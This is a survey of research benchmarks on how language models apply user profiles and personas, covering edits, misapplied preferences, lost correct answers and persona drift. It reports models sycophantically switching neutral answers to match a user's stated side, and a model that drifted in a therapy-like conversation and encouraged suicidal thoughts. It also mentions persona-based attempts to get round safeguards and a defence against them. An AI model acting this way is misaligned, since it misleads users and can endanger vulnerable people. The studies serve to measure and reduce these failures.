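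*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) gives each answer two scores, one for following the newer preference and one for showing the influence of the outdated preference. A generic answer gets zero on both, so the scores distinguish a model that follows the old evidence instead of the edit from a model that ignores the person altogether. For Ruth, the researcher would first confirm that the model signs with her full name when it has only the edited profile and with her initial when it has only the old emails. They would then supply both and count how many new emails are signed with her full name, her initial or neither.

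## Which preferences the model applies, and when

An edit test shows what one line of a profile does, but a profile like Ruth's has many lines. In any response, the model can ignore some lines, let a few determine most of what it writes, or apply a line to a task where it doesn't belong.

### Personas that determine too much

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured how strongly a persona determines a model's answers and which lines of the persona matter most. They built personas for 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries, using 31 of each respondent's own survey answers. Ten lines gave facts such as country, age and health, and the other 21 gave values, such as "Caring for nature and the environment: Like me". Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as each respondent, and the researchers compared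 these answers with the respondent's own. No model inferred or wrote the personas, so errors of inference can't explain the results.

Their main measure is

variance explained by the persona = R² × (variance of the model's answers / variance of people's answers)

R² is the share of the variance in a set of answers that a regression can predict from the 31 lines. Multiplying it by the ratio of the model's variance to people's puts every result on a scale where 1 is the total variance among real people. On whether children should learn obedience, GPT-5-mini had an R² of 0.814 and a variance 1.494 times that of people, which gives 1.22. The persona produced more variance in the model's answers than there was in total in people's answers. The corresponding figure for people was 0.228.

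The table gives averages over the 15 questions. The "typical answer" is what a regression fitted to other people's answers predicts for someone with the same persona.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance the persona explains | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance it leaves unexplained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Correlation with the typical answer | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
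| Correlation with the actual person's answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The persona explained two to three times as much variance in the models' answers as in people's, yet the models' answers were only weakly related to those of the people described. Both can be true because people's answers also depend on things the persona leaves out. For example, ten people with identical personas, all of whom care a great deal about nature, might rate their worry about climate change on a scale from 1 to 5 as 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5, an average of 3.9. A model whose answer depends only on the persona might answer 4 for all ten, which is very close to the average but wrong for six of them.

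Some of this failure is unavoidable, because the persona contains nothing to show which of the ten would answer 2. Even the regression fitted to people's answers had a correlation of only 0.44 with individuals. The models' correlations were about three fifths of that, so they also misjudged what the lines imply about a person. Their agreement with individuals came almost entirely through the typical answer. If Gemini's answers carried no other information about the person, its correlation would be about 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26, close to the observed 0.28.

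Noise in the survey makes people look less predictable than they are, but it can't plausibly explain the gap, because more than three quarters of the variation in people's answers to a typical question would have to be noise. Asking the model again doesn't restore the missing variety. When GPT-5-mini answered three times as the same persona, the variance between runs was only 12 percent of the variance in people's answers that the persona leaves unexplained. More information about each person may not help much, since the answers of Peng and colleagues' far more detailed digital twins also correlated only weakly with those of the people they represented.

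### The lines that do the work

Suchecki and Florès also used Shapley decomposition to divide the explained variance among the 31 lines. They added the lines to the regression in many different orders and averaged how much each one improved the prediction. In both models, the line closest in meaning to the question usually accounted for a large share of the explained variance.

| Question | Closest line in the persona | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
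|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should government reduce income differences? | Equal treatment | 14% | 48% | 67% |
| Should children learn obedience? | Following rules | 10% | 39% | 67% |
| Do you feel responsible for reducing climate change? | Caring for nature | 25% | 54% | 62% |
| How worried are you about climate change? | Caring for nature | 48% | 48% | 70% |

People's country was the best predictor of their answers to the first three questions, although it has no obvious connection in meaning to those questions. A reader who guessed which profile lines mattered by comparing their wording with the question would often be right about GPT-5-mini but wrong about people.

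The models relied on about as many lines as people's answers would justify. On average, the top three lines accounted for 58 percent of the explained variance in GPT-5-mini's answers and 60 percent in people's. The models differed from people in which lines mattered and how strongly. The prompt may have contributed to these differences, because it always put the values last, directly before the question, and the researchers did not vary the order.

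On one question, about interest in politics, the persona had too little effect. GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for 89 percent of the personas, compared with 33 percent of people. The persona explained only 0.054 of the variance in the model's answers, compared with 0.208 for people. A model can therefore rely too much on a profile for one question and hardly at all for another, where it mostly follows its default behaviour.

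### Withholding the strongest lines

The decomposition finds lines that predict the answers, but in a regression a line may predict an answer only because it correlates with another line that the model uses. To test whether the model was using the lines it found, Suchecki and Florès withheld the three strongest lines for each question from 1,000 of the personas. In one version they deleted the lines, and in the other they kept the labels and replaced the values with "not recorded" to keep the prompt about the same length. They ran this experiment only on GPT-5-mini.

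With the full persona, the explained variance in this sample was 0.427. It fell to 0.230 when the researchers deleted the lines and to 0.219 when they marked them as not recorded. About half of the persona's effect disappeared either way, so the shorter prompt was evidently not the main cause. Slightly more than half of the individual answers changed, compared with about 30 percent when they ran an identical prompt twice.

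The model also relied more on the remaining 28 lines. On their own, these lines could account for 0.184 of the variance when the full persona was in the prompt, and 0.230 when the top three lines were withheld. This increase offset (0.230 − 0.184) / (0.427 − 0.184), or about 19 percent, of what the withheld lines had contributed.

In an earlier run, the researchers removed the lines one at a time. When they removed the strongest line, the second-ranked line became the strongest predictor for 13 of 15 questions. They call this cue substitution and consider it their most direct evidence of an ordered hierarchy. The count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second-ranked line would become the strongest predictor even if the model kept using the remaining lines exactly as before. The rise from 0.184 to 0.230 is better evidence that the model changed how it weighted the lines.

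The results also differed widely between questions, which the averages don't show. Withholding the persona's lines on household income, health and main activity left only about a tenth of its effect on answers about life satisfaction. On whether to admit immigrants of a different ethnic group, the persona's effect grew by about a quarter when lines were withheld, and a liking for new experiences became the strongest predictor.

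Deleting a line therefore doesn't ensure that the model stops making assumptions about that subject. Someone who removes "equal treatment" from a persona because it misrepresents their politics may get answers that the model derives from "helping others" instead. GPT-5-mini's answers also became more uniform when it had less information, with the most common answer to each question rising on average from 45 to 55 percent of the total. Suchecki and Florès remark that nothing in the output signals the missing information, but their prompt required one of the listed options with no explanation, so the model had no way to express doubt.

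### Two rates for relevance

Every persona line in the survey study could plausibly bear on an attitude question. Assistants also receive profiles alongside tasks where some lines have no place, and a test of relevance has to cover both situations. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, use two rates. For each pairing of a task and a preference, let g = 1 if the preference belongs in the response and g = 0 if it doesn't, and let z = 1 if the response shows the preference. Then

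appropriate application rate = share of cases with z = 1 among those with g = 1

misapplication rate = share of cases with z = 1 among those with g = 0

A perfectly selective model scores 100 percent on the first measure and 0 on the second. A model that applies every preference scores 100 percent on both, and one that ignores the profile scores close to 0 on both.

Suppose Ruth's profile mentions her dry humour, and she makes 100 requests. A joke would suit 40 of them, such as notes to close colleagues, and would be out of place in the other 60, such as insurance claims and letters of condolence. The table compares a prompt that mentions her humour with one that tells the model to follow her profile closely.

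| | Mild prompt | Forceful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes where they belong | 24 of 40 (60%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Jokes where they don't | 12 of 60 (20%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Adherence over all requests | 36% | 78% |
| Requests handled correctly | 72 | 54 |

The forceful prompt more than doubles adherence and raises both rates, but the model handles fewer requests correctly. A benchmark with only the 40 suitable requests would show a clear improvement.

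Like adherence, neither rate subtracts the default behaviour, so researchers also need to run the same tasks without the profile.

### Formal letters with informal preferences

Yoon and colleagues used these rates to test whether models can leave a preference out. They wrote 10 fictional profiles with about 152 entries each. Most entries were facts, but five in each profile were preferences about the model's role, style, tone, text markers such as emojis, and what to call the user. The models wrote messages for 39 combinations of recipient and task, such as asking a court clerk for an accommodation at a hearing. On average, 1.7 of the five preferences suited the message. In a letter to a tax officer, for example, bold type might be acceptable but jokes would not.

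DeepSeek-R1 judged whether each message showed each preference, and agreed with a human annotator on 89 percent of a sample of 300. The table gives results for six of the ten models, all of which newer versions have since replaced. The last two columns show the effect of adding an instruction to include only preferences appropriate to the task.

| Model | Applied where it belongs | Applied where it doesn't | Belongs, with instruction | Doesn't, with instruction |
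|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% | 85% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 61% | 85% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 53% | 85% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% | 87% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 58% | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 38% | – | – |

Gemini 3 Pro applied unsuitable preferences almost as often as suitable ones. One message to a screening company described a tenant's rental history as "about as empty as a salad bar at a donut convention". Nicknames and emojis were the hardest preferences for the models to leave out. All ten models could list every preference in the long profile when asked, so the weakest models' low application rates did not come from failing to find them.

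Yoon and colleagues conclude that models that adhere more strongly to preferences also misapply them more. Their comparison between models supports this only weakly. The two rates have a correlation of about 0.49 across the ten models, but about 0.07 without Mistral 7B. The four models at the top of the table applied suitable preferences almost equally often, yet their misapplication rates ranged from 41 to 86 percent.

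Comparisons within a model are more informative. In two model families, switching on reasoning raised the rates of both misapplication and appropriate application, as the forceful prompt does in Ruth's example. The added instruction lowered misapplication by 19 to 74 percentage points but appropriate application by less than 4. It also moved Gemini 3 Pro from the worst of the four to the one with the widest gap between the two rates. The models could often tell which preferences were unsuitable when told that it mattered, so much of the misapplication came from how they interpreted the prompt.

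Misapplied preferences can also make a model worse at the task itself. Gemini 3 Pro's score for how well a message achieved its purpose fell from 4.86 to 3.75, on a scale from 1 to 5, when its prompt included preferences. GPT-5.2's score stayed at about 4.9.

### Unneeded details, missing options and agreement

A joke in a letter to an insurer is easy to spot. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* also measures effects that a user would find hard to notice. Its benchmark, PRISK, has 3,000 test cases covering three problems:

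- Irrelevant personalization is the use of personal details in questions that have nothing to do with the user. A model judge scores each response for how well it avoids them.
- Preference narrowing is the loss of useful advice. The researchers pooled the suggestions that models gave to 50 personas, about 20 for each question, and marked the ones useful to each persona. The score is the share of those useful suggestions that the response includes.
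- Sycophancy here means affirming users who are clearly in the wrong, or dropping a neutral position in favour of one the user prefers. A model judge scores how well the response resists this.

The researchers tested 13 models with no personal context, with a profile of ten attributes, with excerpts from invented past conversations ("memory"), and with both profile and memory. The table shows scores averaged over the 13 models, on a scale of 0 to 100 where higher is better.

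| | No context | Profile | Memory | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids irrelevant details | 100.0 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Includes useful options | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Resists sycophancy | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

With both kinds of context, the scores fell by 45.9, 41.7 and 61.7 points. The profile lowered all three scores more than memory did, but the comparison is not quite even because the profile went into every prompt, while a separate step added memory only when it classified the question as needing it. That step may partly explain why memory rarely led to irrelevant details.

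On irrelevant details, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97.3 with a profile, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.7. Every model offered a narrower set of options when given a profile. Even the best included only about half of the useful ones, and the omissions varied with attributes such as the user's gender, age and physical health. Including fewer options is not always a fault, because a response that discusses four in depth may serve someone better than a list of ten.

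To test the profile's role in sycophancy, the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, for example from favouring option A to favouring option B. The response switched to the opposite side in 94.8 percent of cases. The questions called for a neutral answer, so the profile governed the direction of a response that it should not have affected. An ordinary edit test would count this as an excellent result, because the behaviour changed as the text did. An edit test therefore needs tasks where the right result is no change.

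The researchers also had the model consider whether it needed the personal information before answering. This mostly stopped it from including irrelevant details, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 15.6 to 91.0 with both kinds of context. It helped much less with the other problems. After reflecting, GPT-5.4-mini included 45.4 percent of useful options, up from 39.1 percent but far below the 86.5 percent it included without context. Its score for resisting sycophancy rose from 20.3 to 48.0, compared with 99.5 without context. So if Ruth's assistant stops mentioning museums, her profile may still be influencing its advice.

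### Correct answers lost to a preference

Judging whether a joke or a suggestion is appropriate requires some opinion about what the user needs. Factual questions offer a firmer test, because a preference about presentation should never turn a right answer into a wrong one. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, collected about 7,200 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, common sense and popular misconceptions. They paired each question with a preference that should leave the answer unchanged, such as "I prefer straightforward and concise responses", and told the model to tailor its answer to that preference.

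The breakage rate is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without a preference but incorrectly with one. It was about 5 percent for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, 11.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 26 percent for Mistral 7B. The larger models generally had lower rates, though all of these models are now old.

The breakage rate counts the correct answers that become wrong when a preference is added, but not the wrong answers that become correct. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without a preference. With one, it gets 4 of those 80 wrong but corrects 3 of its earlier mistakes. Its breakage rate is 5 percent, though its accuracy drops by only one point, to 79 percent. PRISK measured accuracy instead, on questions adapted from similar tests, and found that adding a profile lowered it by up to 4.3 percent. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues,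 2026) also reports that personalization can distort factual reasoning.

Okite and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B five preferences unrelated to the question, such as a liking for vegan skincare, taken from PrefEval, an earlier benchmark of preference following. The breakage rate was 5.5 percent, almost the same as the 5.6 percent with a relevant preference. The content of the preference therefore can't have mattered much to the total, and some of the loss may come from adding any text at all. A control with neutral text of the same length would show how much, but the study has none.

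A preference's content seemed to matter for some questions. On questions about popular misconceptions, preferences for clarity and brevity broke fewer answers than preferences for context or practical examples, which the researchers suspect led models to overthink simple questions. On some academic questions, the preference disrupted the model's chain of reasoning.

Their remedy is to keep the preference out of the reasoning. One call to the model answers the question without any preference, and a second edits that answer to suit the user, or leaves it alone if the preference is irrelevant. This lowered Llama's breakage rate to just over 1 percent, whether the preferences were relevant, irrelevant or mixed. The design suits preferences about presentation, such as Ruth's six-line limit, but would suit preferences about substance less well, because a dinner plan written for anyone may need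 more than light editing to become vegetarian.

### Good judgment or disobedience

Outside factual questions, a low misapplication rate is good only if the model was right not to apply the preference. When Ruth asks for a letter to a court clerk and the model leaves out her dry humour, it has used good judgment if her profile describes her habits, but disobeyed her if the profile is a set of orders.

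An inferred profile is closer to a description than an instruction. Ruth never asked for dry humour in every letter. A profile writer noticed it in five emails and failed to record that all five went to colleagues. Leaving the joke out of the clerk's letter fits that evidence better than following the profile would. If Ruth had rewritten the line herself as "use dry humour with everyone, including officials", the model could still warn her that the clerk may not be amused, but leaving the joke out without telling her would override an explicit choice.

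The prompt in BenchPreS falls between these cases. It describes the preferences as inferred from past conversations, but adds that they "should be considered in how a response should be constructed". That wording gives a model some reason to apply them all, which may be why one clearer instruction helped so much.

Someone also has to decide which preferences suit which situations. In BenchPreS, three of the paper's authors made these decisions independently, with no input from the users, who are fictional. All three agreed on 94.3 percent of the candidate preferences, and the team discarded the rest. The team also dropped situations that depend on personal relationships, such as negotiating shared responsibilities with a former partner. The resulting labels are reliable for clear breaches of formal convention, but they don't cover the cases where the user's own view would matter most.

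PRISK acknowledges a similar limit. Adapting tone to the user's mood counts as a fault when the question is factual, but it may be welcome in a companionship or mental health app. Larger changes in behaviour did not bring proportional changes in annotators' ratings of usefulness. PRISK concludes that the right amount of personalization depends on the setting and that determining it would take studies of real users.

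An instruction to use only appropriate preferences leaves the model to decide which ones apply. Ruth can read her whole profile, but she can't tell from it which lines will affect her next letter. If the letter lacks humour, she won't know whether the model treated that preference as inappropriate or failed to follow it. She could make the decision herself by stating in the line when it applies, for example "uses dry humour with colleagues".

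If a line states its scope, researchers could also extend that scope to court clerks and check whether the humour then appears in the letter. A model that had left the humour out because it judged it inappropriate should now include it, whereas a model that applies preferences weakly would leave it out both times. BenchPreS, PRISK and the study of lost correctness do not include this test, so their scores can't distinguish a model that respects the user's wishes from one that substitutes its own sense of what is appropriate.

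## Whether the profile still has effect later in a conversation

A profile's effect can fade as a conversation goes on, which researchers call drift. Most tests that remove, swap or edit the profile can't detect drift because they stop after one response.

### How to measure persistence

The basic method is to state a preference once, insert unrelated turns, and then make a request to which the preference applies. Varying the number of turns in between shows how the effect changes with distance. Each distance also needs a run that never had the profile, because default behaviour can change as a conversation goes on. If a_d is adherence after d turns with the profile and b_d is adherence without it, the profile's effect at that point is a_d − b_d, and

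persistence after d turns = (a_d − b_d) / (a₀ − b₀)

Suppose 90 percent of Ruth's emails stay under six lines with her profile at the start of a conversation, and 30 percent without it. After 20 turns of brisk messages, the figures are 55 and 45 percent, because the model has begun to copy their style with or without a profile. Adherence is still 55 percent, but the profile's effect has dropped from 60 percentage points to 10, so its persistence is 10/60, or about 17 percent.

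Test questions left in the conversation can distort the result. A question about email length, for example, may strengthen the profile's effect on later replies. Researchers can avoid this by copying the conversation at several points, asking the question only in the copy, and then discarding the copy.

*SPASM* (2026) uses a different baseline. It asks the model the same questions about a persona's concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation and at several points during it, turns the answers into vectors, and measures how far they have moved. This distance reflects any change in the answers, so it doesn't show whether the model has returned to its default behaviour or changed in some other way.

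### Preferences mentioned once

Later benchmarks build on PrefEval, which Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* It has 1,000 preferences, each with a matching request. Each preference is expressed in three ways, from a direct statement to a passing remark, for a total of 3,000 pairs. A generic answer to the request would probably violate the preference. For example, a user who dislikes jazz later asks for travel recommendations in New Orleans. PrefEval doesn't include a run without the preference, but this design partly makes up for that, because models should rarely follow the preference by default. The researchers inserted up to 100,000 tokens of real conversations on other subjects between the preference and the request.

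The first tests covered six models, including Claude 3 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B. For directly stated preferences, adherence fell from about 80 percent to below 30 percent once five turns separated the preference from the request. At ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens, adherence was below 10 percent in most models.

The researchers then added a reminder before the request, asking the model to consider the user's earlier preferences without repeating them. The table shows adherence for three stronger models on one topic, restaurants for travellers.

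| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The reminder doesn't state the preference, so it can help only if the model can still retrieve it. At ten turns, most of Gemini 1.5 Pro's failures therefore came from not applying a preference it could still retrieve. At 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro, which suggests that they could not retrieve the preference, whereas o1-preview still could.

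Retrieving the five exchanges in the conversation most similar to the request, and including them with it, gave the best results for most models. Fine-tuning Mistral 7B on examples with up to ten turns between the preference and the request also improved its adherence on new topics, even at 70 turns.

The format of the test also matters. When the original six models chose from four options at 3,000 tokens, they picked the one that fitted the preference 42 to 74 percent of the time without a reminder. The options may have prompted the models to use the preference, but they may also have revealed the answer. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that in its own benchmark, a model given no history chose the right option 56 percent of the time, when guessing would give 25 percent. Three of the four options often shared the feature the user disliked, which made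 the fourth stand out.

### Newer models and longer histories

Guo and colleagues tested newer models, such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on RealPref, their benchmark of 100 invented users and 1,300 preferences. Claude Sonnet 4 judged how well each open-ended response recognized the preference, matched it and helped the user.

One of its comparisons varied the distance between preference and request while keeping the history at about 142,000 tokens. In one version, the unrelated conversations were spread among the user's own. In the other, 105,000 tokens of them came at the end, just before the request. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored significantly lower in the second version, so distance matters even when total length stays the same.

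Both models also declined significantly at every step as the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no consistent decline, probably because it seldom applied the preferences even in short conversations. The lack of a decline can therefore mean either that the effect lasts or that it was weak from the start.

When the history was 142,000 tokens long, a reminder of about 35 tokens helped GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini as much as searching the history did, but at 247,000 tokens searching worked better. All the models did worse when they had to extend a preference to a new subject, such as inferring a taste for eco-friendly cleaning supplies from a taste for eco-friendly cosmetics.

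*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness using its benchmark, PersonaMem. The researchers gave 15 models histories of up to 20 single-topic sessions, in which the user's preferences changed over time. The models chose from four replies to each question. The researchers had removed questions that a model could answer without the history, so a model that ignored the history should score about 25 percent.

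| What the question required | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recalling why a preference changed | 72% |
| Tracing how a preference changed | 62% |
| Recalling a fact the user had shared | 46% |
| Acknowledging the latest preference | 43% |
| Recommending something that fits the preference | 43% |
| Applying a preference to a new kind of situation | 36% |
| Suggesting something the user had not tried | 18% |

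A model that can explain why Ruth stopped using exclamation marks may still put one in her next email, so asking a model what it knows about a user is a poor test of whether that knowledge affects its work.

Average accuracy fell from 74 percent one session after the user last mentioned the relevant preference to 46 percent after two. It then mostly stayed between 35 and 50 percent, with no steady decline up to 20 sessions. All 15 models are now old, and even GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro trail the current ones.

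In these tests the model has to find the preference in a long conversation, and a written profile sent with each request shortens that search. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI models such as GPT-5 on preferences that users revealed only indirectly, and accuracy was 37 to 48 percent. A much smaller model trained to reason over the full history reached 53 percent. A model trained to condense the history into a readable memory of 2,000 tokens, and to answer from that alone, reached 55 percent with one sixteenth of the input. So a short text can replace a long history without loss of accuracy, at least when the model has been trained to write that text for the kind of question being asked.

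### Personas that fade

A profile's effect may fade during a conversation even if the profile is in every prompt. Developers usually put a persona in the system prompt, a text that comes before the conversation and that the software should resend with every turn. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different instructions, such as "Always reply in French". Within eight rounds, Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 were following their instructions noticeably less.

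Recent models also drift from their assigned personas. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6. Each model played a student with moderate or severe ADHD who tells a friend about a day at school. After every four turns, all four models rated the latest messages without seeing the persona. They scored how strongly the messages showed 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54. With no further prompting, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns.

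The researchers compared three kinds of message for slowing this decline: a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona, a repeat of the complete persona, and a specific correction. Another model wrote the correction by comparing the latest ratings with the first ones and describing, in two to four sentences, which behaviours to strengthen or tone down. The researchers sent messages either at set times or whenever the total had moved more than about four points from its first value. The last column shows how much each kind of message slowed the decline from the second rating onward, the point after which the messages could start to take effect.

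| Message | When sent | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Fixed reminder | Set times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Fixed reminder | After a shift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Complete persona | Set times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Complete persona | After a shift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | After a shift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

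Repeating the persona raised the later ratings, so at least part of their decline came from a loss of the persona's effect. Ratings might also have fallen because later parts of a conversation give a student fewer occasions to show symptoms. Waiting for a shift before intervening had no clear advantage over intervening at set times.

Each message stayed in the prompt for only one reply, and its effect was brief. When messages containing the complete persona were sent at set times, the total rose by an average of 0.82 points from one rating to the next if a message had arrived in between, and fell by an average of 5.19 points if none had. Part of this difference comes from the steep fall at the start of every conversation, before any message arrived.

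The 87 percent for specific corrections is less impressive than it looks. With these corrections, the total still fell by 7.7 points over the whole conversation, compared with 19.9 points without any message. The model that wrote the corrections also had access to the ratings used to measure success, so it could name the items whose ratings needed to go up.

Specific corrections also differed from the other messages because they were meant to return the model to its own behaviour in the first four turns, with the persona text only as background. If Ruth changed her profile halfway through a conversation, a system using such corrections might treat the new behaviour as drift and undo it. Repeating the current profile would keep her edit, but it was less effective in this experiment.

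Reminders may also make models apply preferences where they don't belong, which PrefEval does not test, as *PairPref* (2026) points out.

### A persona missing from the system prompt

Sometimes the profile loses its effect because the software stops sending it. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced such a case in a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of automated status checks, the agent began to refer to Paul as someone else and told its user it couldn't message them. The software had included the persona in the system prompt when it started a session but left it out whenever it resumed one. The resumed session still contained the earlier conversation, in which the model had spoken as Paul.

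Fraile Navarro then deliberately reproduced the fault. In 37 of 40 sessions without the persona in the system prompt, the agent failed in at least one way, such as treating the user's message as meant for someone else. It did not fail in any of the 20 sessions that kept the persona there. All ten sessions with a single status check failed, so more checks could not raise the failure rate. Restoring the persona fixed all ten sessions in which Fraile Navarro tried it.

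The earlier conversation was sometimes enough to sustain the persona. When a human exchange full of references to Paul replaced the status checks, none of 20 sessions failed, even without the persona in the system prompt. The exchange came from a person and also differed in content from the checks, so either difference could explain the result.

Replies could look normal even when the persona was missing. When the user's greeting left out the name Paul, none of ten agents without the persona failed visibly, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked who was speaking. The study covers one model and one kind of software, though developers have reported the same omission in several other agent systems. Anyone testing a profile late in a conversation should first check what the software sends to the model, because the visible transcript won't show that the profile is missing.

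### Drift away from the default assistant

Paul's persona gave way to the default assistant, but a model can also drift away from its default behaviour. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this drift using 57 real coding sessions donated by developers. They copied each session at several points, told the model to set the coding aside, and asked a short question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A judge scored from 0 to 3 how well the answer kept to the reserved manner of a trained assistant. For comparison, the researchers asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure.

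Of 23 models tested on one session of 1,242 turns, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. In one case, the model chose Python after the coding session but denied having preferences after the filler. Some signs of the shift did not depend on a judge. For instance, four Claude models more often broke an instruction to output only a single command. A profile's rules about format could fail in the same way.

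Across all 57 sessions, the shift had appeared by the first test, a tenth of the way through, and became slightly smaller afterwards. Its measured size depends heavily on the judge. The main judge's scores showed an average shift of 0.165 points, but scores from the five judges in a follow-up differed even on its direction. Ding and colleagues therefore rely more on differences between models. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all, with Claude Fable 5.1 in between.

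An anchoring message, a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens inserted just before the question, largely reversed the shift. It stated that the model was an AI assistant and demonstrated the required output format. Nearly all the models returned almost to the top score. But the message also stated that the model had no aesthetic preferences, which is close to the answer the judge scored highly. On four other output formats, an exchange with the same structure but no mention of the assistant persona helped just as much. The message therefore seems to work as a general interruption that returns the model to its usual manner. The experiment does not show that it would restore the effect of a personal profile.

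In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of drift inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's internal activity while it played hundreds of characters, such as a reviewer, a bard or a ghost, and when it answered as itself. The difference between the average activity in the two cases gives a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis. A response's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its default character.

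In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing. They moved well away from it in conversations resembling therapy and in discussions of AI's own nature. In one, a distressed user talked with Llama 3.3 70B, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The remedy that Lu and colleagues propose acts on the activity directly:

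h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's internal activity at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the minimum position allowed. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises the position to 5. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. Applying this to several layers at once cut harmful responses by nearly 60 percent on prompts that used a persona to get around the model's safeguards, with no loss on tests of ability. The limit might weaken a harmless persona too, because it holds the model near its default character.

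The two studies disagree about coding, which moved models away from the assistant persona in Ding and colleagues' tests but not in Lu and colleagues'. Ding and colleagues used much longer, real sessions and scored the wording of answers, while Lu and colleagues measured internal activity along a particular direction. Ding and colleagues also changed a model's activity along a direction of this kind, but this did not reproduce the shift in its answers, so the two studies may be measuring different things.

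### Why the effect fades

Researchers have proposed three causes of drift, and more than one may operate at once.

**Fading attention.** For each new token, the model distributes weights that add up to 1 over all the earlier tokens, in many separate calculations called attention heads. The weight that falls on the system prompt is

π(t) = sum of α(t, i) over the tokens i in the system prompt

where α(t, i) is the weight on token i when the model produces token t. If the weights were equal, a 500-token prompt would receive half of the total in a conversation of 1,000 tokens and 2.5 percent in one of 20,000. In a small version of Llama 2, Li and colleagues found a different pattern. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns, so length alone can't account for it.

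They stress that the fall in attention was only correlated with the fall in adherence. Their remedy, which increases attention to the system prompt, gives better evidence that attention affects adherence. It kept the model closer to its instructions with less loss of performance than two other methods. Zhao and colleagues also found more attention to the stated preference after fine-tuning, but the training may have changed many other things.

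Fading attention can't explain every case. Its effect should grow as a conversation gets longer, but the shift in the coding sessions appeared early and then stopped growing. In 169 instances, the software shortened a session by replacing older parts with a summary, and the average score hardly changed. Paul's failures also did not increase with the number of status checks.

**Competing context.** The content of recent text can also outweigh the profile. In Li and colleagues' experiment, each chatbot lost its own instruction and gradually took on the other's. Ding and colleagues found that real sessions shifted the models more than filler of equal length, and that shuffled or unrelated sessions shifted them about as much as the original sessions did. Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message alone explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in responses' positions on the Assistant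 Axis.

The inserted turns in PrefEval may weaken the effect of the user's preference even though they don't contradict it, because each one shows an assistant giving an answer that ignores the user's tastes, and a model may continue that pattern. Consistent with this explanation, Claude 3 Sonnet followed the first preference more often when Zhao and colleagues scattered others through the conversation, even if the new ones concerned different topics. The researchers suggest that the extra preferences increased the model's attention to all of them, which would also fit the first cause.

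Developers train a model to behave as a particular assistant, and it may return to that character when nothing keeps it in another role. Paul's reversion to Claude is the clearest example. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) provides broader evidence from 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, the embeddings (numerical representations) of its responses ended up in a different region from those of other models. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend.

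When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's region, but by unequal amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano moved easily. How long a profile lasts may therefore depend on the conversation partner as well as the model. The trained character can't be the only influence on behaviour, because the therapy conversations and coding sessions moved models away from it.

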